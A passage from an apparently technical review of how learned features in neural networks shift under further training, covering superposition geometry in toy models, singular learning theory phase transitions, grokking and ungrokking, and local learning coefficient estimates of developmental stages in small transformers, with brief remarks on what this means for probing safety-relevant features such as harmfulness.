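With more features, there are many ways to overlap. To tell them apart, Elhage and colleagues define a feature's dimensionality, the share of a dimension that it gets:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator adds up how strongly all the features, including this one, project onto its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself gets 1. In an antipodal pair each feature gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and in a pentagon, where the squared cosines add up to 2.5, each gets 2/5.

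Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They might have found shares of every size, but the shares clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
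| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of finding how repelling charges spread out over a sphere. Larger networks combine small shapes at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that such neat geometry was partly specific to their model.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, explain where the shapes come from. They trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each and added up the shares within every network. The total came close to *m* each time, so the networks left almost no capacity unused. They then proved that if the total is exactly *m*, every feature satisfies

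*FW*ᵢ = *κW*ᵢ, where *F* = *WWᵀ*

If the features' shares add up to the number of dimensions that the network uses, multiplying a feature's direction by the matrix *F* only stretches it, by a factor *κ*. This follows because each share has an upper limit, and the limits add up to the same number. Every share must therefore be at its limit, which is possible only if *F* just stretches the feature's direction.

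Ivanov and colleagues call this result spectral localization. Features with different values of *κ* are at right angles and don't interfere, so they divide into separate groups. Their example is a network that stores rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails as an antipodal pair on a line at right angles to that plane. If the feature directions have length 1, *κ* is 3/2 for the triangle and 2 for the pair. Each feature's share of a dimension is 1/*κ*, which is 2/3 in the triangle and 1/2 in the pair, and the shares add up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3 dimensions.

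If real networks were organized like this, training could rearrange one group of features without changing the others. A harmfulness feature could then stay unchanged when new data affected only other groups. But Ivanov and colleagues confirmed the full use of capacity only in toy models, and even there the grouping weakened at high sparsity, with a few features spread over several groups. They also show that, if all features are equally sparse, these arrangements meet a condition under which the groups' subspaces stop moving during training. This alone doesn't guarantee that the network would return to the same arrangement after new data disturbed it.

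### Making one feature rarer

In the experiment closest to retraining on different data, Elhage and colleagues varied how often just one feature was active. They started with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5 percent of inputs, for which the best arrangement is a regular pentagon. Up to a point, changing how often the one feature was active only stretched the pentagon. The other four directions were further from that feature's direction when it was active more often and closer when it was active less often.

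Once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, which made it active on roughly 2 percent of inputs, the best arrangement changed abruptly. The other four features formed two antipodal pairs, and the rare one's column had length 0. The loss curves of the two geometries cross at this point, as in the two-feature case, so this is also a first-order change.

The loss formula suggests why representing a rare feature adds more error than it removes. Representing it helps only when it is active, but its neighbours produce false activation in its output whenever they are active. It also leaves less room for the other four features. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they interfere positively, whereas in two antipodal pairs a feature that is active alone causes no positive interference.

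In the terms used for real networks, the rare feature is lost, since a probe would find no trace of it in the hidden layer. The other four are harder to classify, but they are best described as re-packed, because each is still present but its direction and its overlaps with the others have changed together. When the whole arrangement is rotated to fit the old one as well as possible, two of these features are 9 degrees from their old directions and two are 27 degrees away, which gives cosines of 0.99 and 0.89. But no linear map converts the new arrangement exactly into the old one, because it would have to turn two opposite directions into two that are not opposite.

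Elhage and colleagues found it hard to get clean results because training often got stuck in the wrong geometry, so they had to fit each network several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss. The failed runs made it possible to plot the loss of each geometry on both sides of the crossing. They are also a reason for caution about retraining. The crossing shows which geometry is best for the new data, but a network whose features already form a pentagon may keep that geometry long after two antipodal pairs would be better.

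Harmful requests nearly vanish from the data when a developer fine-tunes on tax documents. If a feature vanishes entirely, so that *x*ⱼ is always 0, the direction *W*ⱼ adds nothing to the hidden layer and can affect the loss only through false traces in output *j*. An antipodal pair with no bias produces no false traces, so the gradient for *W*ⱼ is zero and the direction stays where it was, unless training also shrinks unused weights. A pentagon does produce some false traces, and training can remove them by shortening *W*ⱼ or lowering the bias. If it lowers the bias far enough, the hidden layer would still encode the feature if it ever came back, but the output would not respond. This follows from the formula and is not an experimental result, but it is a simple way changed use could arise.

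### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that weren't independent. When features were always active together, though with different values, the networks tended to put them at right angles so that they didn't interfere, or side by side if there was no room for that. Features that never occurred together tended to become antipodal pairs.

When the network had too little room to represent two correlated features *a* and *b* separately, it merged them by representing (*a* + *b*)/√2 and discarding (*a* − *b*)/√2, losing the information about which was stronger. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged when the features were active on up to about 5 percent of inputs. One pair merged between about 5 and 15 percent, two between 15 and 20 percent, and all three above 25 percent.

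Merged features are easy to miss with a probe. Suppose harmful requests in the training data were always bluntly worded, and a network with limited capacity merged harmfulness with bluntness. A newly trained probe for harmfulness would do fairly well on requests like those in the training data. It would fail on polite harmful requests and blunt harmless ones, which the network would now represent in the same direction.

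### Why more data can favour a more complex geometry

Which geometry prevails depends on the amount of data as well as on sparsity and importance. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

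The theory is Bayesian. Instead of training one network, one considers every possible setting of the weights and gives each a probability according to how well it fits *n* training examples and how plausible it was beforehand. (From here on *n* counts examples, not features.) Adding up the probability of all the settings near one geometry shows how strongly the data favour that geometry. The *free energy* is minus the logarithm of this total, before the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, and for large *n* it is approximately

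*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

where log is the natural logarithm. The geometry with the lowest free energy has the most probability.

The first term is the total loss on the data. In the second, *λ* is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how precisely the weights have to be set. As *ε* shrinks, the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within *ε* of the solution's own shrinks roughly as *ε* to the power *λ*. For a solution at the bottom of an ordinary *d*-dimensional bowl, *λ* is *d*/2. Each direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss lowers *λ* by 1/2, at least in simple cases. A solution with a low *λ* therefore occupies more volume at a given level of accuracy, and counts as simpler in the formula.

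For example, if a complex geometry has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a *λ* that is 2 higher, it is favored when 0.01*n* is greater than 2 log *n*, or above about *n* = 1,460. At 500 examples, its loss advantage is 5 and its complexity penalty is 12.4. At 3,000 examples, the advantage is 30 and the penalty is 16. Because the loss term grows in proportion to *n* and the complexity term only with log *n*, a geometry with a lower loss is always favored once *n* is large enough.

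Chen and colleagues applied this to six features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature active at a time. They proved that regular polygons are critical points, places where the gradient is zero, and worked out *λ* for several of them:

| Geometry | *λ* | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth feature dropped | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Hexagon, all six features stored | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The values of *λ* can be checked by counting the parameter directions that change the loss and halving the total. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, which gives 18 directions. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, so 17 directions remain and *λ* is 8.5. In the pentagon, the two weights and the bias of the unused feature can also vary over some range without changing the loss, so 14 directions remain and *λ* is 7.

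With these numbers, and a constant term that Chen and colleagues estimated from the prior probabilities, the formula predicts that the hexagon overtakes the pentagon at 601 examples. Without the constant, it predicts about 445, so at this scale the approximation is fairly sensitive to a term that the theory doesn't fully explain. They then sampled weights from the actual Bayesian distribution, using ten datasets at each size. The samples switched from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples. Below 400 examples, the team could not classify the samples reliably.

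In this transition the network gains a feature and rearranges the other five. The angle between neighbouring directions shrinks from 72 to 60 degrees, so the projection of one on the next rises from 0.31 to 0.5 of its length. A monitor that measured only the projection on one feature's direction would get a stronger signal from that feature's neighbours, even if that direction had not changed. This problem can arise wherever there is superposition, because unrelated features can raise one another's scores. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes to the input.

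### Jumps during a training run

A Bayesian transition is a change in the distribution over all possible weights as the amount of data increases, not a process in which one network changes from one geometry to another. Developers train networks with gradient descent, which updates a single set of weights step by step on a mostly fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues call a jump during this kind of training a dynamical transition.

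Elhage and colleagues had already seen these jumps in one network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs. During training, individual features suddenly changed their share of a dimension, and the loss dropped at the same moments. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such jumps, each too small to see separately. Abrupt changes also occur in small networks that learn arithmetic.

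Chen and colleagues trained their six-feature network on 1,000 examples. To make jumps more likely, they started it near a square in which only four features had directions, but fewer than a third of the runs from 30 random seeds contained a jump. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from weights sampled from the Bayesian distribution at 100 examples. In both experiments, the loss tended to stay level for long stretches, at values matching the critical points they had calculated, and then fall suddenly to another such value.

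Chen and colleagues also estimated *λ* during training, using a method that researchers have since applied to transformers. Each time the loss dropped, the estimate rose. Some estimates for the simplest geometries were negative, which is impossible for the true *λ*, but they report that the estimates were still in the right order. So training moved from simple arrangements with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss, which is also the order in which they become favoured as the amount of data grows.

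The agreement is only partial. The clearest Bayesian transition, from pentagon to hexagon, never occurred in training, even with 1,000 examples, well above the predicted switch at 601. Chen and colleagues suggest that this transition may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. A geometry can have most of the probability and still be hard to reach if every path to it from the network's current state first raises the loss.

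They therefore propose a weaker link, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, in which every jump in training corresponds to a Bayesian transition between the same two geometries, but a Bayesian transition need not have a corresponding jump. Of the eight kinds of jump they observed, their analysis supports the hypothesis for six and is inconclusive for two. The Bayesian transitions for those two would occur at small amounts of data, where the free-energy formula is least reliable. This is reasonable support for the hypothesis in one tiny network.

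The failure to reach the hexagon is probably the more important result for retraining. A feature may keep its direction through further training because the old arrangement is still the best one, or only because gradient descent has not reached a better one. In the second case, a longer run or a larger learning rate might still change the feature.

### From partial to full representation

Language models have thousands of dimensions, far more than the two in which these polygons form. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of toy model with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active in a typical input, and varied its width *m*. They gave all features the same importance and, at first, the same frequency.

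In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of nearly equal length and the other with directions of almost no length. The features were identical, so nothing in the data determined which ones the network would drop. As the width grew, the network represented a larger fraction of the features, and at a critical width it represented all of them. Even the narrow networks used superposition, because they always stored more features than they had dimensions.

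Guo and colleagues explain the critical width by comparing two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it causes interference, which decreases as the network gets wider. If *Ē* is the average number of active features and *n* is again the number of features, the costs become comparable at a width of about

*m** ~ *Ē* log(*n*/*Ē*)

With 50 active features out of 10,000, the critical width is 265 multiplied by a constant of order one. Below this width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and making the network somewhat wider reduces the loss only a little. Well above it, the loss comes from interference, and doubling the width halves the loss.

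Guo and colleagues call this transition continuous because the fraction of represented features reaches 1 without a jump. This is compatible with the abrupt changes in small networks, because the outcome for each feature is still almost all-or-nothing. Below the critical width, the lengths of the directions fall into two separate groups. Anyone who tracked only the average would see gradual improvement and would not see that particular features were either present or missing.

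When the features differed in frequency, the networks represented the most frequent ones first and the rarest last. The frequent ones also took up more than an equal share of the dimensions. This is worrying for rare value-relevant features such as harmfulness. Guo and colleagues gave all features equal importance, however, and in the phase diagram of Elhage and colleagues a sufficiently important feature stays represented. But "important" here means useful for reducing the training loss, and a feature that matters a great deal for safety may help very little in predicting ordinary text.

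Fine-tuning doesn't usually change a model's width, but it does change which features occur and how often, so it can move the critical width. Training a small model to imitate a large one changes the width directly. Guo and colleagues cite work in which such small models stopped improving below a width given by the same formula, apparently because they had dropped features. Guo and colleagues haven't tested their own predictions on the features of language models, and their theory assumes that every feature is a direction.

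### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model can produce several of the outcomes that matter for retraining. A feature can be lost, as in the pentagon experiment, two features can merge, and features can be re-packed when another one appears or disappears.

Feature directions can also change without any cause in the data, because rotating the hidden layer leaves *WᵀW*, and so the output, unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore had to rotate their solutions into alignment before comparing them.

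In these toy models, a feature's use almost never changes while its direction stays the same, because the same matrix *W* both encodes the features and reads them out. Only the biases can separate a feature's direction from its readout. At some of the critical points that Chen and colleagues found, a feature has a non-zero direction but a bias so negative that its output is always 0. In a language model, many layers with their own weights lie between a feature and the output, so there are far more ways for the feature's use to change while its direction stays the same. Elhage and colleagues also built a version with separate input and output weights, which had to compute the absolute value of each feature. It could do this for more features than it had room to handle separately, but the function it had to compute was fixed.

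The model's most serious limitation for the question of values is that the data generator fixes its features. Feature 3 is the third number in the input before and after any transition, and the network is trained only to reproduce the input. The network can store feature 3 in its own direction, store it in a direction that overlaps with others, merge it with feature 4 or drop it, but it cannot replace feature 3 with a better description of the inputs. An agent in an ontological crisis finds that its old concepts describe the world poorly and has to replace them. To see a network replace one way of computing with another, researchers need a task that it can solve in more than one way.

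## What grokking rebuilds inside a network

Modular addition works like counting hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. A network can memorize the answer to every pair of numbers in its training data, or learn a rule that also works for pairs it has never seen. Small networks often memorize the answers quickly and learn the rule much later. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*. A network that groks ends up computing its answers differently from when it had only memorized them.

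### Generalization long after memorization

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, and the symbols didn't indicate that 14 comes before 15. The network had to infer how the numbers relate from the equations alone.

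In the best-known run, the network trained on a random half of the equations and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of those right.

The delay was longer when data was scarce. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, removing another 1 percent of the data when the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. With plenty of data, the network learned the training and test equations closer together in time. On some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, it never generalized, even with 95 percent of the table. *Weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, helped most. It more than halved the data needed compared with most other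 changes to the training.

Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of networks that had generalized. In some of the networks trained on modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle.

### Addition on circles

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what the circle was for. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible input pairs.

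The trained network's embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector, places every number on several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* lies at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The attention and the layer after it then combine the two numbers:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

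sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, the output weights give each possible answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

On the twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 9 is at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbour 3 gets 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

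With 113 numbers, one circle separates the right answer from the runner-up only narrowly. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. But the network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the computation. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the output scores cut the loss by 70 percent, so the rest had only been adding noise. Removing the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73). They found broadly the same mechanism in networks with other random seeds, depths and moduli.

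### A gradual change behind a sudden jump

Knowing the final mechanism, the team could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures, which track a hidden change before it affects accuracy. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output scores, so it falls as the circular mechanism improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network can rely on memorized answers, and rises as the network comes to depend on the circular mechanism.

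In the main run, where every epoch was one update on the whole training set, the two measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

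For 8,000 epochs, the network was changing how it answered the training questions while its ordinary training and test losses stayed nearly flat. Anyone who watched only its behavior would have concluded that training no longer had any effect. Test performance jumped in the last phase, when weight decay removed most of the memorized answers.

A simulation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) shows how a gradual change can cause a jump. It replaces memorization and the general method with fixed tables of answers, each with an adjustable strength. Both tables add to the score of the right answer on a training pair. On an unseen pair, only the general method's table does, while the memorization table adds to the score of a wrong answer.

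Suppose the strengths of the general method and memorization always add up to 20. On a training pair, the right answer always scores 20, and the network gives it a probability of almost 100 percent. On an unseen pair, the right answer gets a probability of about 2 percent when the general method has strength 8 and memorization has strength 12. If the strengths are reversed, the probability is about 98 percent. Test accuracy therefore rises from 0 to 100 percent as the general method's share of the total strength grows from 40 to 60 percent.

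Nanda and colleagues could compute their progress measures only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network would use, so nobody could have used the measures to watch for a change in an unknown mechanism. The researchers also note that the measures are specific to small networks on one task and don't predict when a transition will happen.

### Why the network switches

Varma and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, explain the switch by *circuit efficiency*. A circuit here is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into scores, and it is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. Training minimizes

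total loss = prediction loss + *α* · ½‖*θ*‖²

where *θ* is the list of all the weights and *α* sets the strength of weight decay. Even after every training answer is right, higher scores still reduce the prediction loss because they make the network more confident. Larger weights raise the scores but also raise the second term. If the general circuit gets the same scores from smaller weights, the total loss falls as the network shifts from memorization to the general circuit.

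Grokking also requires that the general circuit be slower to learn, since otherwise the network would use it from the start. In the simulation, the improvement was no longer delayed when the network learned both circuits equally fast, and there was no improvement when the general circuit was the less efficient one.

The account also explains why the amount of data matters. A circuit that has learned the rule can handle new examples without additional weight, but memorization needs more weight for almost every new example. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorization is more efficient and above which the general circuit is. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted *ungrokking*, in which a network that has already generalized goes back to memorizing when trained further on a small enough part of its data. Their experiments confirmed this, with test accuracy falling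 from perfect to low. They also found that some networks trained on datasets near the critical size improved late and only partially, in one case to 83 percent test accuracy.

Networks often forget old skills when they learn new ones, but ungrokking shows that they can also lose features in retraining without any new material. Retraining on only some of the old examples is enough to replace a representation that worked perfectly with a worse one.

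Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) give a different explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. In *lazy* training, the network fits the data by combining its features differently while the features themselves barely change from their random initialization, whereas in *rich* training the features change too. On this account, the network first fits the training data with features poorly suited to the task, and it generalizes once it learns better ones.

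The accounts differ most clearly on regularization, the general term for weight decay and other pressures towards simpler solutions. The circuit efficiency account needs weight decay, or something that acts like it, to drive the switch, while the lazy-to-rich account doesn't. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularization, but Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked with weight decay deliberately turned off. Other researchers have suggested that instabilities in the optimizer can act as a hidden regularizer, so that run doesn't refute the efficiency account.

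The accounts also differ on how the representation changes. In the first, two mechanisms exist side by side and one gradually takes over, which fits the rise in excluded loss. In the second, the network's existing features turn into better ones. Both could be true of the same run if lazy training produces the memorizing circuit. *Omnigrok* (2022) suggests weight size as a possible common cause. Networks that start with large weights fit their training data quickly, then drift slowly towards the smaller weights at which they generalize.

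If the lazy-to-rich account is right, fine-tuning that barely moves the weights should leave the features mostly unchanged. If circuit efficiency is the main cause, whether the features change depends more on which examples the new data include and how long weight decay acts.

### When the new representation settles

Several papers from 2026 measure how many dimensions a representation effectively uses before, during and after grokking. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along direction *i*, two common measures are

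participation ratio = 1 / Σᵢ *p*ᵢ²

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

With four equal shares, both give 4. With one share of 90 percent and one of 10, the first gives 1.2 and the second 1.4. For weights, the squared singular values of the matrix replace the variances.

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, used the participation ratio to measure the effective dimension of activations in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention. In the deepest layer of a network learning modular addition, the dimension dropped abruptly a few times near the transition, while the shallow layers hardly changed. Kazanskii also reports that "dimensionality collapse" always came before grokking, but defines collapse as the first time the dimension falls below half its initial value. In the ordinary runs this happened at about 19,100 steps on average, and grokking came at 283,400. The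 early halving and the abrupt drops near the transition must therefore be separate events.

Kazanskii then added a penalty on variance outside a chosen number of directions, and the average time to grokking fell from 362,100 steps to 6,900, a factor of 52. This suggests that the dimension of the activations has some causal influence on when a network generalizes. But the factor of 52 overstates the penalty's benefit, because the comparison runs used weak weight decay. With stronger weight decay and no penalty, the networks needed 27,200 steps on average, about four times as many as with the penalty. In small transformers, the penalty at best halved the time. In wider transformers it did harm. With the penalty, only two of five runs grokked at twice the width and one of five at four times the width, while all ten grokked without it.

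In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) asks whether a measurement taken at the transition describes the finished network. Truong trained MLPs on arithmetic modulo 59 and tracked the effective rank of the embedding weights for 200,000 steps. At the transition, defined as the first step with 90 percent test accuracy, the rank was three to five times its final value, though not in every setting. Two settings had ranks of 46 and 48 at the transition, but the first fell only to 42 by the end of training, while the second fell to 12. The first setting also never quite reached perfect accuracy.

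After the transition, the MLPs typically needed another 17,000 to 18,000 steps to complete 90 percent of the remaining drop in rank, about as long as they had taken to grok. Reaching 80 percent typically took more than 10,000 steps. In a one-layer transformer, the lag was similar or longer, but the rank at the transition was only 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. The transformer experiments used three seeds per setting, and some runs never generalized.

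The size of the lag depended on the network's design. Truong compared two transformers that differed only in LayerNorm, a step that brings each activation vector to a standard mean and spread. By the transition, 87 percent of the total compression was complete without LayerNorm, but only 25 percent with it. Truong then tested whether this was because LayerNorm makes the network insensitive to the scale of its embeddings. The test, fixed in advance, used a simpler kind of normalization with the same effect on scale. Compression was still 90 percent complete by the transition, so that explanation failed, and the cause remains unknown. Truong warns that the LayerNorm comparison used few seeds and shorter runs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

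These results have had limited checking. Kazanskii and Truong each worked alone and published their code. For independent support, Truong cites a 2022 workshop paper by Brown and colleagues, in which the dimension of a network's activations rose as it began to generalize and then fell below its earlier level. Kazanskii measured hidden activations and Truong measured embedding weights, so Kazanskii's early halving doesn't contradict Truong's late compression. A third measure that Truong cites, of how well the frequencies work together, reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking, so the representation doesn't change at a single moment.

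Some other reports of a change in dimension at grokking concern the dynamics of training, not the number of directions that a representation uses. Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, studied how gradient updates spread in cascades and found that a dimension of these cascades crosses 1 at the transition. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a gradual rise in a similar quantity, from about 0.90 to 1.20.

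A safety audit of a checkpoint can be accurate for that checkpoint and still be a poor guide to the same network after more training, even if the network's test scores had already levelled off.

### New concepts or a new method

Grokking replaces the network's method of computing an answer. Whether it also replaces concepts depends on what counts as a concept. The inputs and outputs are the same 113 numbers throughout, and a probe could probably identify each number from its embedding both before and after grokking. The final embedding adds relations between the numbers. The number 14 starts as an arbitrary symbol and ends up at a definite position on each of five circles, at a fixed angle from 15. In the terms used earlier, this is a rebuilt feature, because the network can now group and combine numbers in ways it could not before.

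With 113 numbers and 128 activations, a linear map from the old embedding to the new one could fit every number even if the old embedding was unstructured. But in that case, a map fitted on only 100 of the numbers would put the other 13 in the wrong places.

This change is much milder than an ontological crisis. Every number in the old scheme has exactly one counterpart in the new one, so a goal such as "sound an alarm when the answer is 7" means the same thing before and after. In de Blanc's example, an agent moves from classical to quantum physics and has no exact translation between the two.

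Cleanup may still weaken some dispositions. Suppose a network had memorized an exception, such as refusing to answer 5 + 5, and later training never included that pair. Weight decay would tend to erode the exception, and the general rule would then produce 10. By the same reasoning, a refusal learned case by case should be more fragile than one that follows from a general feature such as harmfulness. Ungrokking suggests the opposite risk, that memorized cases could replace a general feature when later training contains too few examples. These experiments, which contain no values or refusals, tested neither prediction.

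There is little evidence from larger and more realistic systems. *Omnigrok* reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker than in arithmetic and needed a slightly unusual setup. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) tracked the pathways that examples take through a language model during pretraining and found that they kept changing after the loss had converged. The researchers interpret this as a move towards "smarter memorization", in which the model encodes more of what different examples have in common. This resembles circuit formation in that the internals change while the loss stays flat. But a pathway records which parts of the model process an example, and it can change while the features keep their meaning.

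The circles on which language models place days and months are also weak evidence of grokking. They show that large models can use the same kind of representation as the arithmetic networks, but researchers can't tell from a finished model whether its circles replaced memorized answers or formed early in training. To find out, they have to follow particular features and circuits across many checkpoints.

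## Developmental stages in small transformers

Nanda and colleagues could follow the hidden change in their arithmetic network only because they had already worked out its final mechanism. Nobody has such an account of a whole language model. Researchers in *developmental interpretability* therefore first divide a training run into stages, using a measure that doesn't require them to know the mechanism, and then look for the structure that formed in each stage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, gives as typical questions whether capabilities develop through phase transitions and which stages come before a particular mechanism.

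The usual measure is the local learning coefficient (LLC, *λ* in the free-energy formula), which is low when the weights can vary in many ways without changing the loss. Chen and colleagues had found that its estimated value rose at each jump in their toy model. Much of the work on transformers comes from the research organization Timaeus.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can directly compute the volume of good weights around a solution with millions of weights. Researchers instead disturb the weights at random and measure how much the loss rises on average:

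*λ̂* = *nβ* · (average of *L*(*w*) over the samples − *L*(*w**))

Here *w** stands for the checkpoint's weights and *n* for the number of examples. The samples *w* have a probability proportional to

exp(−*nβL*(*w*) − (*γ*/2) · ‖*w* − *w**‖²)

so the sampler favours weights with a low loss that are close to the checkpoint. The inverse temperature *β* sets how strongly it favours a low loss, and the localization strength *γ* sets how strongly it stays close.

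To draw the samples, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with added noise. Starting from the checkpoint, the program computes the gradient on a small batch of data, moves the weights a little downhill and a little back towards *w**, adds random noise and records the loss:

*w* (new) = *w* − (*ε*/2) · [*nβ* · ∂*L*/∂*w* + *γ*(*w* − *w**)] + noise with variance *ε*

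It repeats this a few hundred or a few thousand times, in several independent chains.

A simple case shows why the average is informative. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as *aw*², and *γ* is negligible. The average *w*² over the samples is then 1/(2*nβa*), so the loss rises by 1/(2*nβ*) on average, and multiplying by *nβ* gives ½ whatever the value of *a*. If the loss rises as *w*⁴, the result is ¼, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes 0. So each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to the estimate, as it does to *λ*, and directions in which the loss is flatter than quadratic add less.

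But in practice *γ* is large enough to affect the estimate. A direction along which the loss has second derivative *μ* contributes only ½ · *nβμ*/(*nβμ* + *γ*) to the estimate, which is ¼ when *nβμ* equals *γ*. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied only the sampler's settings on one trained model and found that the estimate changed log-linearly with *γ*.

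The step size is another source of bias. If *ε* is too small, the chains don't move far enough to converge. If it is too large, the estimate can explode or, worse, be wrong but still look plausible. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that ordinary SGLD may return wrong values without obvious warning, whereas a version that rescales the steps for each weight fails visibly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the bias would probably remain even with very long chains.

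*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that *β* affects the estimates, although in theory it shouldn't, because the formula multiplies by it again. With the paper's settings, the estimates for the Pythia language models were only in the hundreds, although the models have millions to billions of weights. The paper calls such values unrealistic.

Another problem is that the theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. We might expect a sampler started there to find lower losses and return a negative estimate. With strong enough localization the estimates are stable anyway, and nobody has explained why. For these reasons, researchers mostly trust the order of the estimates and the shape of the curve over training, rather than the exact values.

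### The stages of two small models

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers. One was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned *in-context linear regression*. Each input contains example pairs that fit a hidden rule, and then a new number. Given (1, 3), (2, 6) and then 4, for example, the model should answer about 12. The rule changes with every input, so the model has to work it out from the examples.

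They smoothed each LLC curve and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. Each run had five stages:

| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | The language model predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | It starts to use token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form; the LLC falls |
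| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model starts to learn from context |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change found |
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | The regression model ignores the examples and always answers about 0, the best guess without them |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | It learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs; the LLC falls |
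| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | The decline continues; the LLC falls further |
| LR5 | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

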